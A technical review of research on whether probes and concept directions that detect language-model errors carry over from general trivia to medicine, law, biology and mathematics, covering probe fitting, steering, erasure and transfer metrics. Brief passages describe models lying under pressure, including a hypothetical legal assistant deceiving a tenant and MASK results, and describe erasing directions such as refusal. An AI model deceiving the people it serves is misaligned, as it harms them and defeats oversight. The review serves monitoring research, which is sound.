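# Do General Concept Directions Transfer to Domain-Specific Model Errors?

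## What concept directions are and how transfer is tested

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers before it produces its next word, and researchers can learn a good deal about an answer from those numbers. The usual tool is a probe, which is a small, typically linear classifier trained to detect one property from them. Suppose a team builds a probe for wrong answers by asking a model several thousand trivia questions, marking each answer right or wrong, and training the probe to tell the two groups apart. The probe does well on new trivia questions. A hospital then applies it, unchanged, to a medical assistant that runs on the same model, hoping it will flag answers that miss an emergency or name the wrong drug.

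The probe was not trained on medical errors. It may still detect them if trivia errors and medical errors produce the same pattern inside the model. If the pattern is specific to trivia, or only reflects how wrong trivia answers tend to look (longer or vaguer, for example), the probe will miss the hospital's medical errors. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They fitted probes on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and scored them on BioASQ, a set of biology questions, and five other datasets.

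### Hidden states, layers and tokens

A model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own vector of numbers, called a hidden state or activation and written h. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define the hidden state as the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added to it. Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the models Azizian and colleagues used, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each hidden state, so an answer of fifty tokens produces 1,400 of these vectors.

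How well a probe detects errors depends on which token's hidden state it reads. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) compared several positions and found that the signal of correctness peaks at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". On trivia answers from the model Mistral-7b-instruct, a probe scored 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.85 at the answer itself, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A hidden state at the end of the question is computed before the model answers. It may show whether the model is likely to get the question right, but it cannot separate a right answer from a wrong one when the model samples both.

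### Fitting a direction

A concept direction is a vector in the space of hidden states along which examples with some property differ from examples without it. A truth direction, for instance, separates true from false statements, or correct from incorrect answers. The simplest way to get one is to average the hidden states of each group and subtract:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average over correct answers and μ₋ is the average over wrong ones. Marks and Tegmark built probes this way in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), using short factual statements such as the false claim that the city of Denver is in Vietnam.

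Logistic regression searches for a direction instead. With yᵢ = +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, it picks the weights w and the offset b that minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The first term grows when an answer is on the wrong side of the boundary. The second keeps the weights small, so the probe depends less on quirks of a few examples. The fitted weight vector w is the concept direction.

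Another method needs matched pairs, such as a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. It takes the difference within each pair and finds the line along which these differences vary most, their first principal component:

dₖ = h(xₖ⁺) − h(xₖ⁻),  v = PC₁(d₁, …, dₙ)

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary because v and −v define the same line. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, chooses the sign by comparing the two groups' average scores and flipping v if the group that should score higher scores lower.

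Different methods can give quite different vectors from the same data. Suppose hidden states have just two numbers, and both are higher by 1 on average for correct answers than for wrong ones. Within each group, the first number has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The difference of means is (1, 1), but the best separating direction is proportional to (0.25, 1) because the noisier number gets less weight. In general, that direction is Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ and μ₋ are the group means for correct and wrong answers and Σ is the covariance within the groups. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction given unlimited data and groups with the same covariance. This correction depends on the noise in the training data, though, and medical text may be noisy in other ways. Marks and Tegmark apply it only when the test data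 come from the same dataset as the training data.

Principal components have a different risk. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) point out that if length or formatting accounts for most of the variation between correct and incorrect programs, the first component captures length or formatting and loses the correctness signal. The difference of means keeps that signal but mixes it with every other property that differs on average between the two groups.

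### Reading and writing

To read a direction, one projects a hidden state onto it, s = h·v/‖v‖, and treats the result as a score. Writing means changing the hidden state while the model generates. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, and erasure removes it by projection. For a v of length one, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the two operations in compact form:

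steering: h′ = h + αv

erasure: h′ = h − (h·v)v

With h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the reading is 3. Steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4), and erasure gives (0, 4). Neither operation changes the second coordinate, because its axis is perpendicular to v.

Projecting out a single direction may leave the concept readable along others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeats the step, fitting a probe, projecting out its direction, and fitting another probe on what remains. *LEACE* (2023) instead uses a closed-form formula to make the smallest change to the hidden states that leaves them with zero covariance with the label.

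A direction that detects a concept well may still be poor at changing the model's behavior. Marks and Tegmark fitted directions on statements about cities and used them to push LLaMA-2-13B toward treating false Spanish–English translations as true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels the false statement true as confidently as it does a real truth. The difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction 0.13, although the two classified the translations about equally well. Sadeghi and Becker built a range of directions from the noise-corrected one to the plain difference of means, and compared them while holding the disturbance to unrelated text equal. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference of means than the best direction for detection was. So even if the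 hospital's probe detected medical errors, that would not show that adding its direction would correct them.

### Scoring transfer

Transfer is how well a direction performs on data from a domain or task it was not fitted on. A domain here means a field of knowledge or work, such as medicine, law or programming, not a task format such as multiple choice. The standard metric is AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn positive example scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one.

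Suppose a probe gives two correct answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two wrong answers scores of 0.6 and 0.1. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one makes four pairs. The correct answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so AUROC is three out of four, or 0.75.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If all four scores were halved, AUROC would stay at 0.75, but an alarm set to go off below 0.5 would go off for every answer, right or wrong. A good AUROC in a new domain therefore doesn't show which threshold will work there. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank wrong answers above right ones, and reversing the sign of its scores would turn an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7. Orgad and colleagues count such reversals as transfer by taking the larger of the two values. This is fair for testing whether a signal exists, but too generous for a deployed probe,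 because its owner needs labelled examples from the new domain to find out that the sign has flipped.

To compare several domains, researchers fit a probe on each, test every probe on every domain, and enter the AUROCs in a grid called the transfer matrix. The diagonal cells show results on the training domain, and the other cells show transfer. The transfer gap is the mean AUROC on the training domain minus the mean AUROC on other domains. The gap can also be computed across datasets. *U-Space* (2026) does this for a linear probe on question-answering benchmarks and reports an AUROC of 0.81 on the training benchmark and 0.65 on others, a gap of 0.16. Since 0.5 is chance, the probe lost about half of its advantage over guessing. Among answers of matched length, the gap was slightly wider, at 0.18.

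The grid also separates studies that apply a general direction to medicine from studies that build a direction from medical examples and test it on other medical examples. A high score in the second kind shows that medical errors can be read from hidden states, but the hospital with its trivia probe needs evidence from the first kind.

Gaps need interpreting too, because part of a gap can come from the labels. Wrong trivia answers may differ from right ones in length or phrasing, and a probe can exploit that at home and fail abroad. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to block the shortcut. They appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained the probe to judge whether the appended word was accurate. Since right and wrong answers each appear equally often with either word, length and style alone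 no longer help. Their probes are small neural networks rather than linear ones, all fitted on TriviaQA. For the model Gemma-2-2b-it the AUROCs were:

| Training labels | TriviaQA (home) | HaluEval | PopQA | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or wrong | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| "True"/"False" matches or not | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.06 |

The comparison is imperfect because the two probes also read different tokens. A small gap also doesn't mean that a probe is accurate. On Llama-3.2-3B, the second kind of probe scored 0.69 in its training domain and 0.71 and 0.68 in two others. That is almost no gap, but 0.69 is a poor score for a detector used to support a diagnosis.

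Datasets differ in more than their subject, so a probe's failure on a medical dataset is hard to attribute to medicine itself. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) started with 500 medical exam questions and changed one thing at a time. Testing the probe on medical specialties absent from its training data lowered AUROC by about 0.03, while testing it on a different collection of medical exam questions lowered AUROC by 0.21. If that second collection had also come from a new field, a researcher might well have attributed the larger drop to the field.

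### Four kinds of failure

Wrong answers include knowledge gaps and slips. A knowledge gap is an error made because the model lacks the fact or skill. For example, a model may have learned nothing in training about how two rarely combined drugs interact and still give a confident dose. A slip is an error on a question that the model often answers correctly, or whose answer researchers can read from its hidden states. Ribeiro and colleagues show a program that should add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list but instead steps through the odd positions. If the model gets that task right on most other attempts, the faulty program is a slip.

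A lie is a false statement that the model represents as false. For example, a legal assistant instructed to protect a landlord might tell a tenant that the deadline for an appeal has passed, but give the correct, later date when a neutral user asks. A harmful answer need not contain any error; instructions for forging a prescription are harmful because they are accurate.

Telling whether a model lacks knowledge or errs despite having it requires asking the same question repeatedly. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) sampled six answers to each question. If none was correct, they recorded a lack of knowledge. If all six were correct, they recorded knowledge and changed the prompt to see whether the model would then answer wrongly. It did so in 4 to 24 per cent of cases, depending on the model, dataset and prompt. Adding an instruction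 to be factual and precise corrected between 9 and 51 per cent of these errors, but at most about 3 per cent of errors where the model lacked the knowledge. They excluded questions with mixed results, which are harder to classify. Sadeghi and Becker more cautiously call a correct answer "reachable" if at least one of five further samples is correct. Even that criterion would be too lenient for a four-option exam, where five blind guesses include a correct one about 76 per cent of the time.

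Identifying a lie requires comparing what a model says with what it believes, rather than with the facts. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive. The benchmark measures accuracy by comparing that belief with the facts, and honesty by comparing it with what the model says under pressure. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60), so the two need to be measured separately.

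A fitted direction picks up whatever differed between the two groups of training examples. If the groups were lies and honest statements, the probe may not detect a knowledge gap, where the model produces a wrong dose without representing it as wrong. A truth direction should score the forged-prescription instructions as true, because they are accurate. A refusal direction is fitted to separate requests a model refuses from requests it answers, so it responds to the request. A routine question about chest pain looks harmless whether or not the reply misses a heart attack. For two directions of length one, a step of size α along one changes the score on the other by α times the cosine of the angle between them, so the score doesn't change if they are at right angles. But the directions may not be at right angles. Two failures may share a cause, and then one probe may register both.

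Researchers disagree about how much concept directions are shared across domains. One view is that models have general directions, so a probe fitted well in one domain should work in others. Another is that error signals are specific to each domain or skill, so each needs its own probe. A third, which Ying and colleagues call the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, is that general and specific directions coexist in the same hidden states, and a probe fitted on one domain may pick up a mixture of both.

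## The case that general truth directions carry over

The argument that truth directions are general starts from how language models learn. A model learns to predict the next token in text from every field, and in every field a false claim changes what is likely to come next. A reviewer may object to it, a teacher may cross it out, or an appeals court may reverse it. Training could produce a separate falsehood signal for each field, but later layers would then need separate weights to use each one. If a single direction represented falsehood in every field, each later layer would need only one set of weights to detect it, whether the claim was about a river or a drug dose.

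Even in this form, the argument covers slips and lies but not knowledge gaps. If it is right, a direction fitted on one topic should work on unrelated topics, and work better in larger models if those form more abstract representations. Adding new topics to the training data should also help more than adding examples of the same topic, because the quirks of different topics tend to cancel out.

### From number comparisons to forty datasets

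Marks and Tegmark tested the first two predictions in 2023. They fitted probes on "larger than" statements about numbers, such as the false statement that sixty-one is larger than seventy-four, and on the matching "smaller than" statements. They then tested the probes on claims about what Spanish words mean in English. Every probing method they tried exceeded 95 per cent accuracy in LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B.

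In the 70B model, a common direction separated true from false statements for both "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 13B model, the two kinds separated along opposite directions, so a probe fitted on one would have had the wrong sign for the other. Marks and Tegmark explain this with two features, one that correlates with truth in every dataset and one that correlates with truth in some datasets and falsehood in others. Close association is an example of the second, since Paris and France are closely associated both in "Paris is in France", which is true, and in "Paris is not in France", which is false. A probe fitted only on the plain statements picks up both features. Fitting on statements and their opposites cancels the second feature, and this raised accuracy on other datasets.

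These probes seem to measure more than how probable a text is. A plausibility detector would have done well on the Spanish translations, where truth correlated at 0.95 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text, but badly on the negated translations, where the correlation was −0.89. Marks and Tegmark also fitted probes on nonfactual text with likely or unlikely endings, and these fell below chance on datasets where probability and truth diverged. Their steering results are less clear. The number-comparison direction scored 0.66 at making the 70B model treat false translations as true, where 1 is complete success, but the direction from likely and unlikely text scored 0.68.

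The statements in these tests covered very different subjects but were alike in almost every other way. All were short, uncontroversial and easy for the models. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed" using such statements. A disputed legal holding is a much harder test.

Negation remained awkward, and Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler took it up in *Truth Is Universal* (2024). Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, reuse their statements and describe their central finding: the direction that separates true from false affirmative statements does not line up with the general truth direction. Bürger's team therefore describe truth with a small subspace instead of a single line. Write t_G for the general part and t_P for a part whose sign flips when the statement contains "not". True and false affirmative statements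 then differ by t_G + t_P, and negated ones by t_G − t_P. A probe fitted only on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P, and the gap it shows between true and false negated statements is

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

If t_P is the longer of the two, the gap is negative and the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. The model still has a general truth direction, and averaging over both kinds of statement recovers it. A failed transfer may therefore reflect a one-sided training set.

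Bao and colleagues argue that stronger models need this correction less. They fitted probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes worked on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. These results fit the prediction about size, but the test was lenient because they counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as a success.

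In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used ordinary benchmarks instead of single sentences. They first fitted a logistic regression probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The probe reached 82 per cent accuracy on that dataset but only 54 per cent on eight others, where guessing gives 50. Asking the model whether an answer was correct gave 63 per cent both on TruthfulQA and on the other eight. They suspected that the probe had learned features peculiar to TruthfulQA, so they assembled 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, fitted new probes on 14 kinds, and tested them on the other three: short-answer questions, news summaries and sentence completion.

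On the same model, LLaMA2-7b-chat, the difference-of-means probe now averaged 70 per cent across the test sets, against 65 per cent for asking the model. On Mistral-7b it reached 77 per cent, against 64 for the better of two baselines. On LLaMA2-13b-chat it beat asking by only about one point. Accuracy generally rose with the number of task types, but ten examples per dataset, about 400 in all, did roughly as well as 800 per dataset. One would expect this if training on varied tasks removes the quirks of individual datasets and leaves a shared signal.

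The test sets were closer to the training data than the split by task suggests. Two of the eight were short-answer versions of TriviaQA and Natural Questions (a set of questions people typed into Google), and the training pool included long-answer versions of both. None of the eight came from medicine or law. Many of the wrong answers also didn't come from the model being studied, because Liu and colleagues picked wrong options at random or had GPT-4-turbo write convincing false ones. They then selected the most informative attention heads, which are the components that move information between tokens, and joined their outputs into one long vector. Their "hyperplane" lies in the space of these vectors, not in the hidden state of a single layer.

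### When an outside probe beats a home-grown one

If a general direction exists, a probe fitted elsewhere might do better than one fitted in the target domain, provided the outside data are cleaner. Bao and colleagues found that probes fitted on simple statements generally had a higher AUROC on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, than probes fitted on the exam itself. The simple statements covered cities, chemical symbols, animal classes, inventors, Spanish words and assorted facts. The exam covers 57 subjects, including law and medicine, and they used 50 questions from each, pairing every question with its correct answer and one wrong answer. The comparison probes were fitted on 70 per cent of this exam material and tested on the rest.

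One possible explanation is that the labels match the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, the model in this test, more reliably for city statements than for exam questions. The model almost certainly represents the city statements correctly, but it doesn't know the answer to every exam question. Where it doesn't, the probe can't find anything that corresponds to the label "correct", and training on that label adds noise.

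The exam probes also had little training data. Fifty questions from each of 57 subjects, with two answers per question, make 5,700 examples, and the 70 per cent used for training comes to 3,990. The hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear probe can nearly always separate its training labels perfectly, even if it has to fit accidental patterns to do so. The choice of layer may have helped the simple-statement probes too, because the team picked the layer that best separated true from false simple statements.

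So the exam probes may have been a weak baseline. The result is still good evidence for a general direction, since both subject and format changed between training and test. It is weaker evidence about any one profession, because pooling 57 subjects can let good scores in geography and history mask a poor one in professional law.

Although the probe transferred, it was not a good filter. Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question in a set from TriviaQA, and 55.3 per cent of the answers were correct. Their best probe accepted 80.3 per cent of all answers, and 64.1 per cent of those were correct. That means it accepted about 93 per cent of the correct answers and about 65 per cent of the wrong ones.

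Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, got a similar result from only fifty labelled questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science exam. They took the hidden state at the end of each answer, scaled it to length one, and subtracted the mean for wrong answers from the mean for correct ones. To answer a new question, they projected each option onto this direction and picked the highest. Subtracting the wrong answers was essential. When they instead subtracted the hidden state of the question with no answer, the direction mostly captured the presence of an answer, and on three small models it chose worse than the usual method of picking the option with the highest average token probability.

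The next table shows the results of applying the science direction to other tests, as percentage-point changes in accuracy relative to that ordinary method.

| Test | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| MMLU chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a natural ending) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

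The direction came from school science questions, yet it transferred better to world history than to chemistry. On biology, it also outperformed a direction built from MMLU's own biology examples, which gained 7.7 points on Gemma and nothing on Qwen. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to data quality. MMLU has only 10 to 30 such examples per subject, some of them ambiguous, while the science exam's options are clearly right or wrong.

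However, the MMLU tests all used the same format, a question followed by a short candidate answer. When the team used the science direction to choose among five freely written answers to TriviaQA questions, accuracy fell from 36.0 to 35.3 per cent, although perfect selection would have reached 46.7 per cent. They attribute the drop to the change of format, because the last token of a long sentence carries different information from the last token of a two-word answer.

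Armstrong and colleagues conclude against a single general direction. They fitted separate directions on the science exam, MMLU biology and TruthfulQA, and found them close to perpendicular in most models, with cosines no higher than 0.31. This matches the transfer results on TruthfulQA, where the science direction gained 5 to 13 points, compared with 38 to 45 for a direction fitted on that dataset. But the science direction worked well on biology, which doesn't match the low cosines.

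Noise can explain part of the mismatch. Suppose two datasets share the same direction, of length 1, and each small sample adds a random error of length 2. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the two independent errors are almost perpendicular to each other and to the shared direction, so the cosine between the two estimates is only about 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.2. Low cosines between directions fitted on a few dozen examples are therefore poor evidence that the signals are separate. Failed transfer is better evidence, provided both datasets use the same format.

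### Hallucinations in general answers and news

Some failures of transfer come from the way researchers fit the probe. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, an early version of the work later titled *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, fit a nonlinear predictor f to the hidden states at each layer and then look for the directions along which its output changes most. They average the products of its gradients,

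M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

and keep the top eigenvectors of M as concept directions. A final predictor combines the readings from all layers.

They learned such directions from the question-answering part of HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated text, and tested them on its general part. An ordinary logistic regression probe on the best single layer of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 92.8 to 71.0 per cent accuracy, while the combined method fell from 93.7 to 84.6. The difference is larger than it looks, because a baseline that flagged almost nothing as hallucinated still scored 67.3 per cent. Roughly two thirds of the general test items must therefore be free of hallucinations, and the ordinary probe barely beat labelling every item that way. A team that had tried only this probe might have concluded that the two parts share no usable signal. However, both parts belong to one benchmark, and the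 test involved no specialised field.

*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev et al., 2025) studied contextual hallucinations, which are statements that a supplied text does not support. For example, a discharge summary might list a drug that is absent from the patient's notes. In the experiments, OpenAI models continued news articles with a sentence that either was supported by the article or added a made-up detail. A separate model then read the article and the continuation, and a linear probe scored that model's hidden state at the final full stop.

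The probe reached an F₁ score of 0.99 on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* and 0.97 on articles from the BBC. F₁ combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of flags that are correct. The probe's score fell only slightly when it was trained on one collection and tested on the other. A detector based on word overlap dropped from 0.78 to 0.42 in the same kind of test, so the probe relied on more than shared vocabulary.

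The two collections are similar, since both are English-language news and the same instructions produced the made-up details in both. O'Neill and colleagues also built a set of short stories that end in a logical contradiction, such as a bald man going for a haircut. The probe scored 0.75 on these stories, but it had been trained on them, so the score is not a transfer result.

The direction also seems to track, at least in part, whether text is new or repeated. When the team ran the probe over a million passages of unrelated text, the lowest-scoring passages were consistently repetitive. When they added the direction while Gemma-2-2B was writing summaries, 86 per cent of the summaries contained hallucinations and under 5 per cent repeated themselves. Steering the opposite way cut hallucinations to 35 per cent but made 84 per cent of the summaries repetitive. New material in a news summary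 is often unsupported, but a sound diagnosis may appear nowhere in the hospital notes, so the probe could mistake it for a hallucination.

### Long medical and legal answers

A medical or legal assistant writes whole paragraphs that mix right and wrong details. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes to detect fabricated entities in such text, such as names, dates, quantities and citations. They had models write thousands of long, detailed answers and had Claude 4 Sonnet check each entity by web search. They fitted linear probes on these labels and on a smaller set of trivia answers. An entity's score is the highest probe score among its tokens.

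To test the probes on medicine they used HealthBench, a collection of health questions that they kept out of training. The AUROCs were:

| Test set | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | Relation to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.85 | 0.87 | Same source |
| LongFact++ (medical, legal, citation and biography prompts) | 0.87 | 0.89 | Same source |
| HealthBench | 0.86 | 0.87 | New dataset, familiar field |
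| MATH (competition problems) | 0.85 | 0.86 | New field and kind of error |

The probes scored at least as well on HealthBench as on their home data, while measures based on the model's own uncertainty scored no higher than 0.67. But the probes' training prompts came from a thousand detailed topics that included medicine and law, and Obeso and colleagues added 500 prompts about landmark American court cases. The HealthBench results therefore show that a probe with broad training, some of it medical, works on new medical questions, but not that a probe without medical training would. Law has no comparable outside test, and the LongFact++ figure combines legal answers with three other kinds.

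The mathematics result is the more demanding test of a general signal. Probes trained to flag fabricated entities scored about 0.85 at recognising solutions with a wrong final answer, although on the smaller model, sampling ten further answers and measuring their disagreement worked equally well. Versions of the probe that include small trained changes to the model also favour a general signal, because their scores fell by only about 0.02 to 0.04 on text written by a different model. These probes must be comparing the text with what the reading model has learned, rather than relying only on traces that the writing model leaves in its own hidden states.

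Even with an AUROC of 0.87, the linear probes miss many errors. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10 per cent of genuine entities, they caught 58 per cent of the fabricated ones in HealthBench answers on the smaller model and 65 per cent on the larger. Some of the misses may come from faulty labels, since in a check the labelling process found only 81 per cent of the errors the team had planted and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the details left intact. The probes also target only fabricated entities, such as an invented drug trial. They may miss dangerous advice that contains no invented name or number, such as telling someone with crushing chest pain to wait until morning.

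In an experiment similar to the case of the hospital with a trivia probe, Obeso and colleagues also fitted linear probes on TriviaQA answers alone and tested them on long answers from Llama-3.1-8B. These probes detected fabricated entities, but their AUROC was about 0.10 lower than that of probes fitted on long answers, and adding more trivia questions did not close the gap. Probes fitted only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of the trivia probes on trivia. A team that wants one probe for many uses would therefore do better to start with long, varied text, even though its labels cost far more.

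## The case that error signals are specific to their domain

The argument for domain-specific error signals is that a model answers different kinds of questions in different ways. To name the capital of Connecticut, it retrieves an association. To solve a word problem, it carries numbers through several steps, and to say what a court held, it has to match the wording of a ruling to a set of facts. On this view, each task relies mainly on different parts of the model, which fail in different ways. Training rewards predicting the right next token, which doesn't require the model to represent all these failures with one common signal. If the model has no common signal, a probe trained on trivia learns to detect failed retrieval and does little better than chance on legal questions.

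### Several notions of truth

Orgad and colleagues argued in 2024 that error signals are specific to their domain. They fitted a probe on each of ten datasets, including trivia, film roles, arithmetic, film reviews and sentences with ambiguous pronouns, and tested it on the others. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, which looked like evidence for a general direction.

They then compared each result with a baseline that needs no probe, the lowest logit among the answer's tokens. A logit is the number from which a model computes a token's probability, so a low one means the model was unsure about part of its answer. Once they subtracted this baseline, little transfer remained except between datasets that require similar skills. Probes still transferred among three datasets that require recalling facts, and among three that require common sense. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several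 "skill-specific" notions of truth. They could not explain why transfer between trivia and mathematics worked better in one direction than the other.

The subtraction shows that a transferred probe usually ranks errors no better than the model's own uncertainty does. The two may still use different information, because detectors with the same score can catch different errors. Combining them shows whether they do. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a detector from all the output information available when a model answers, then added hidden states. AUROC rose by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple choice. Much of what probes detect may therefore be ordinary uncertainty, which would carry over to new fields but miss confident mistakes.

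Mistakes that a model makes consistently are hard to recognise even within trivia. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to recognise different patterns of error. The probes identified questions that got many different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but questions that repeatedly got the same wrong answer with only 0.59 to 0.67. So a probe could do badly on a new dataset because the model's errors there are more consistent, even if the subject is the same.

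A model could also have several error signals without having a separate one for each field. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) describes two signals, one that depends on information flowing from the question to the answer and one that draws on the answer alone. Both could be present in every field, with the stronger one varying by dataset.

### Seven datasets, seven directions

Azizian and colleagues studied error directions in seven datasets: Natural Questions and SimpleQA (general knowledge), TriviaQA and SQuAD (questions with a passage to read), BioASQ (biology), SVAMP (simple arithmetic) and GSM8K (longer word problems). They collected answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, had a language model mark them, and fitted a logistic regression probe on each dataset. The probes for TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA worked on one another's data, but probes did not transfer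 into or out of biology or mathematics. They found much the same pattern at two token positions and two layers.

They also measured the angles between the probes. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the TriviaQA and Natural Questions pair, which transferred well, was above 0.7. Across all pairs, cosine similarity correlated with transfer at 0.59. Azizian and colleagues call the geometry the cause of the failures, but at that correlation, cosine similarity accounts for only about 35 per cent of the variation in transfer. Their p-value of 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ matches a calculation that treats all 42 train-and-test pairs as independent, although the pairs come from just seven probes.

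The word "orthogonal" in the paper's title is also too strong for many of these pairs. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√3584, or 0.017. A cosine of 0.3 is low, but about eighteen times larger than that.

The team then fitted sparse probes, which replace the squared penalty on the weights with a penalty on their absolute values, λ Σⱼ|wⱼ|. This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, and the dimensions with nonzero weights form the probe's support. The sparse probes detected errors as well as the ordinary probes did. Most pairs of datasets shared less than 15 per cent of their supports, though TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30 per cent.

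Low overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because when several features carry the same information, a sparse probe picks one of them almost arbitrarily. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, measured this instability by refitting sparse classifiers on resampled versions of the same dataset. The number of features that two fits shared, divided by the number that appeared in either, averaged between 0.45 and 0.69, depending on the dataset. Identical selections would give 1. Their features were individual neurons, but the same problem can affect dimensions of the hidden state. The overlap between two domains should therefore be compared with the overlap between two fits in one domain.

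The attempt to rebuild one direction from the others is better evidence. For each target dataset, Azizian and colleagues took the six other probes and looked for the best combination of them,

w = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α₆w₆

using labelled answers from the target to choose the six multipliers. The result did worse than the target's own probe.

Noise alone doesn't easily explain this failure. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that all seven probes were copies of one direction of length 1 with random errors of length 2. Any single probe would have a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.45, with the true direction. The average of six would have a cosine of 6/√(36 + 24), or 0.77, so it should outperform the target's own probe. Since the average did worse, the target's probe must use something the other six lack. This could be a signal specific to biology or arithmetic, or a quirk of the dataset, such as longer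 wrong answers.

More flexible probes did not help. The team trained 16 small neural networks on six datasets, with a gate that chose among them for each input. On the seventh dataset, this mixture did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six, even when the team used the seventh dataset's test results to choose the mixture's settings. The team then tried conformal prediction, a method for setting cautious thresholds.

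A single linear probe fitted on all seven datasets performed almost as well as the probes fitted on each dataset separately, and so did the sum of those seven probes. Azizian and colleagues take the sum's success as a sign that the seven directions are orthogonal, because overlapping directions would interfere. But seven identical directions would also add up without interference, so the result is consistent with both cases. It does show that one probe can work on several tasks if its training data include all of them.

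They also suggest that transfer fails because hidden states from different tasks form separate clusters. Separate clusters are not enough to cause this. If moving from trivia to biology added the same vector c to every hidden state, every score would change by the same amount:

w·(h + c) = w·h + w·c

The threshold would be wrong, but the AUROC would stay the same unless the difference between right and wrong answers also changed.

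### From trivia to biology by way of neurons

Two studies of individual neurons did not find the same isolation of BioASQ. Each layer of a model contains a feed-forward network, which processes one token at a time. Each neuron in this network computes a number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the hidden state. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted a sparse classifier on these neurons using TriviaQA answers. Fewer than one neuron in a thousand received a nonzero weight, and they named the ones that predict errors "H-Neurons", for hallucination.

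In six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the trivia classifier was right 66.0 to 75.5 per cent of the time on BioASQ, compared with 70.1 to 83.6 per cent on trivia. In the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, its accuracy fell from 82.7 per cent on trivia to 74.3 per cent on BioASQ. A classifier that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons in that model reached 66.9 per cent on BioASQ, so part of the signal that transfers is spread widely through the network.

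Cavus and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma 3 4B. Their trivia classifier had an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia and 0.87 on BioASQ, while a classifier fitted on BioASQ scored 0.97 on BioASQ but only 0.63 on trivia. The angle between the two classifiers' directions is the same in both cases, so it can't explain why the trivia classifier transferred better.

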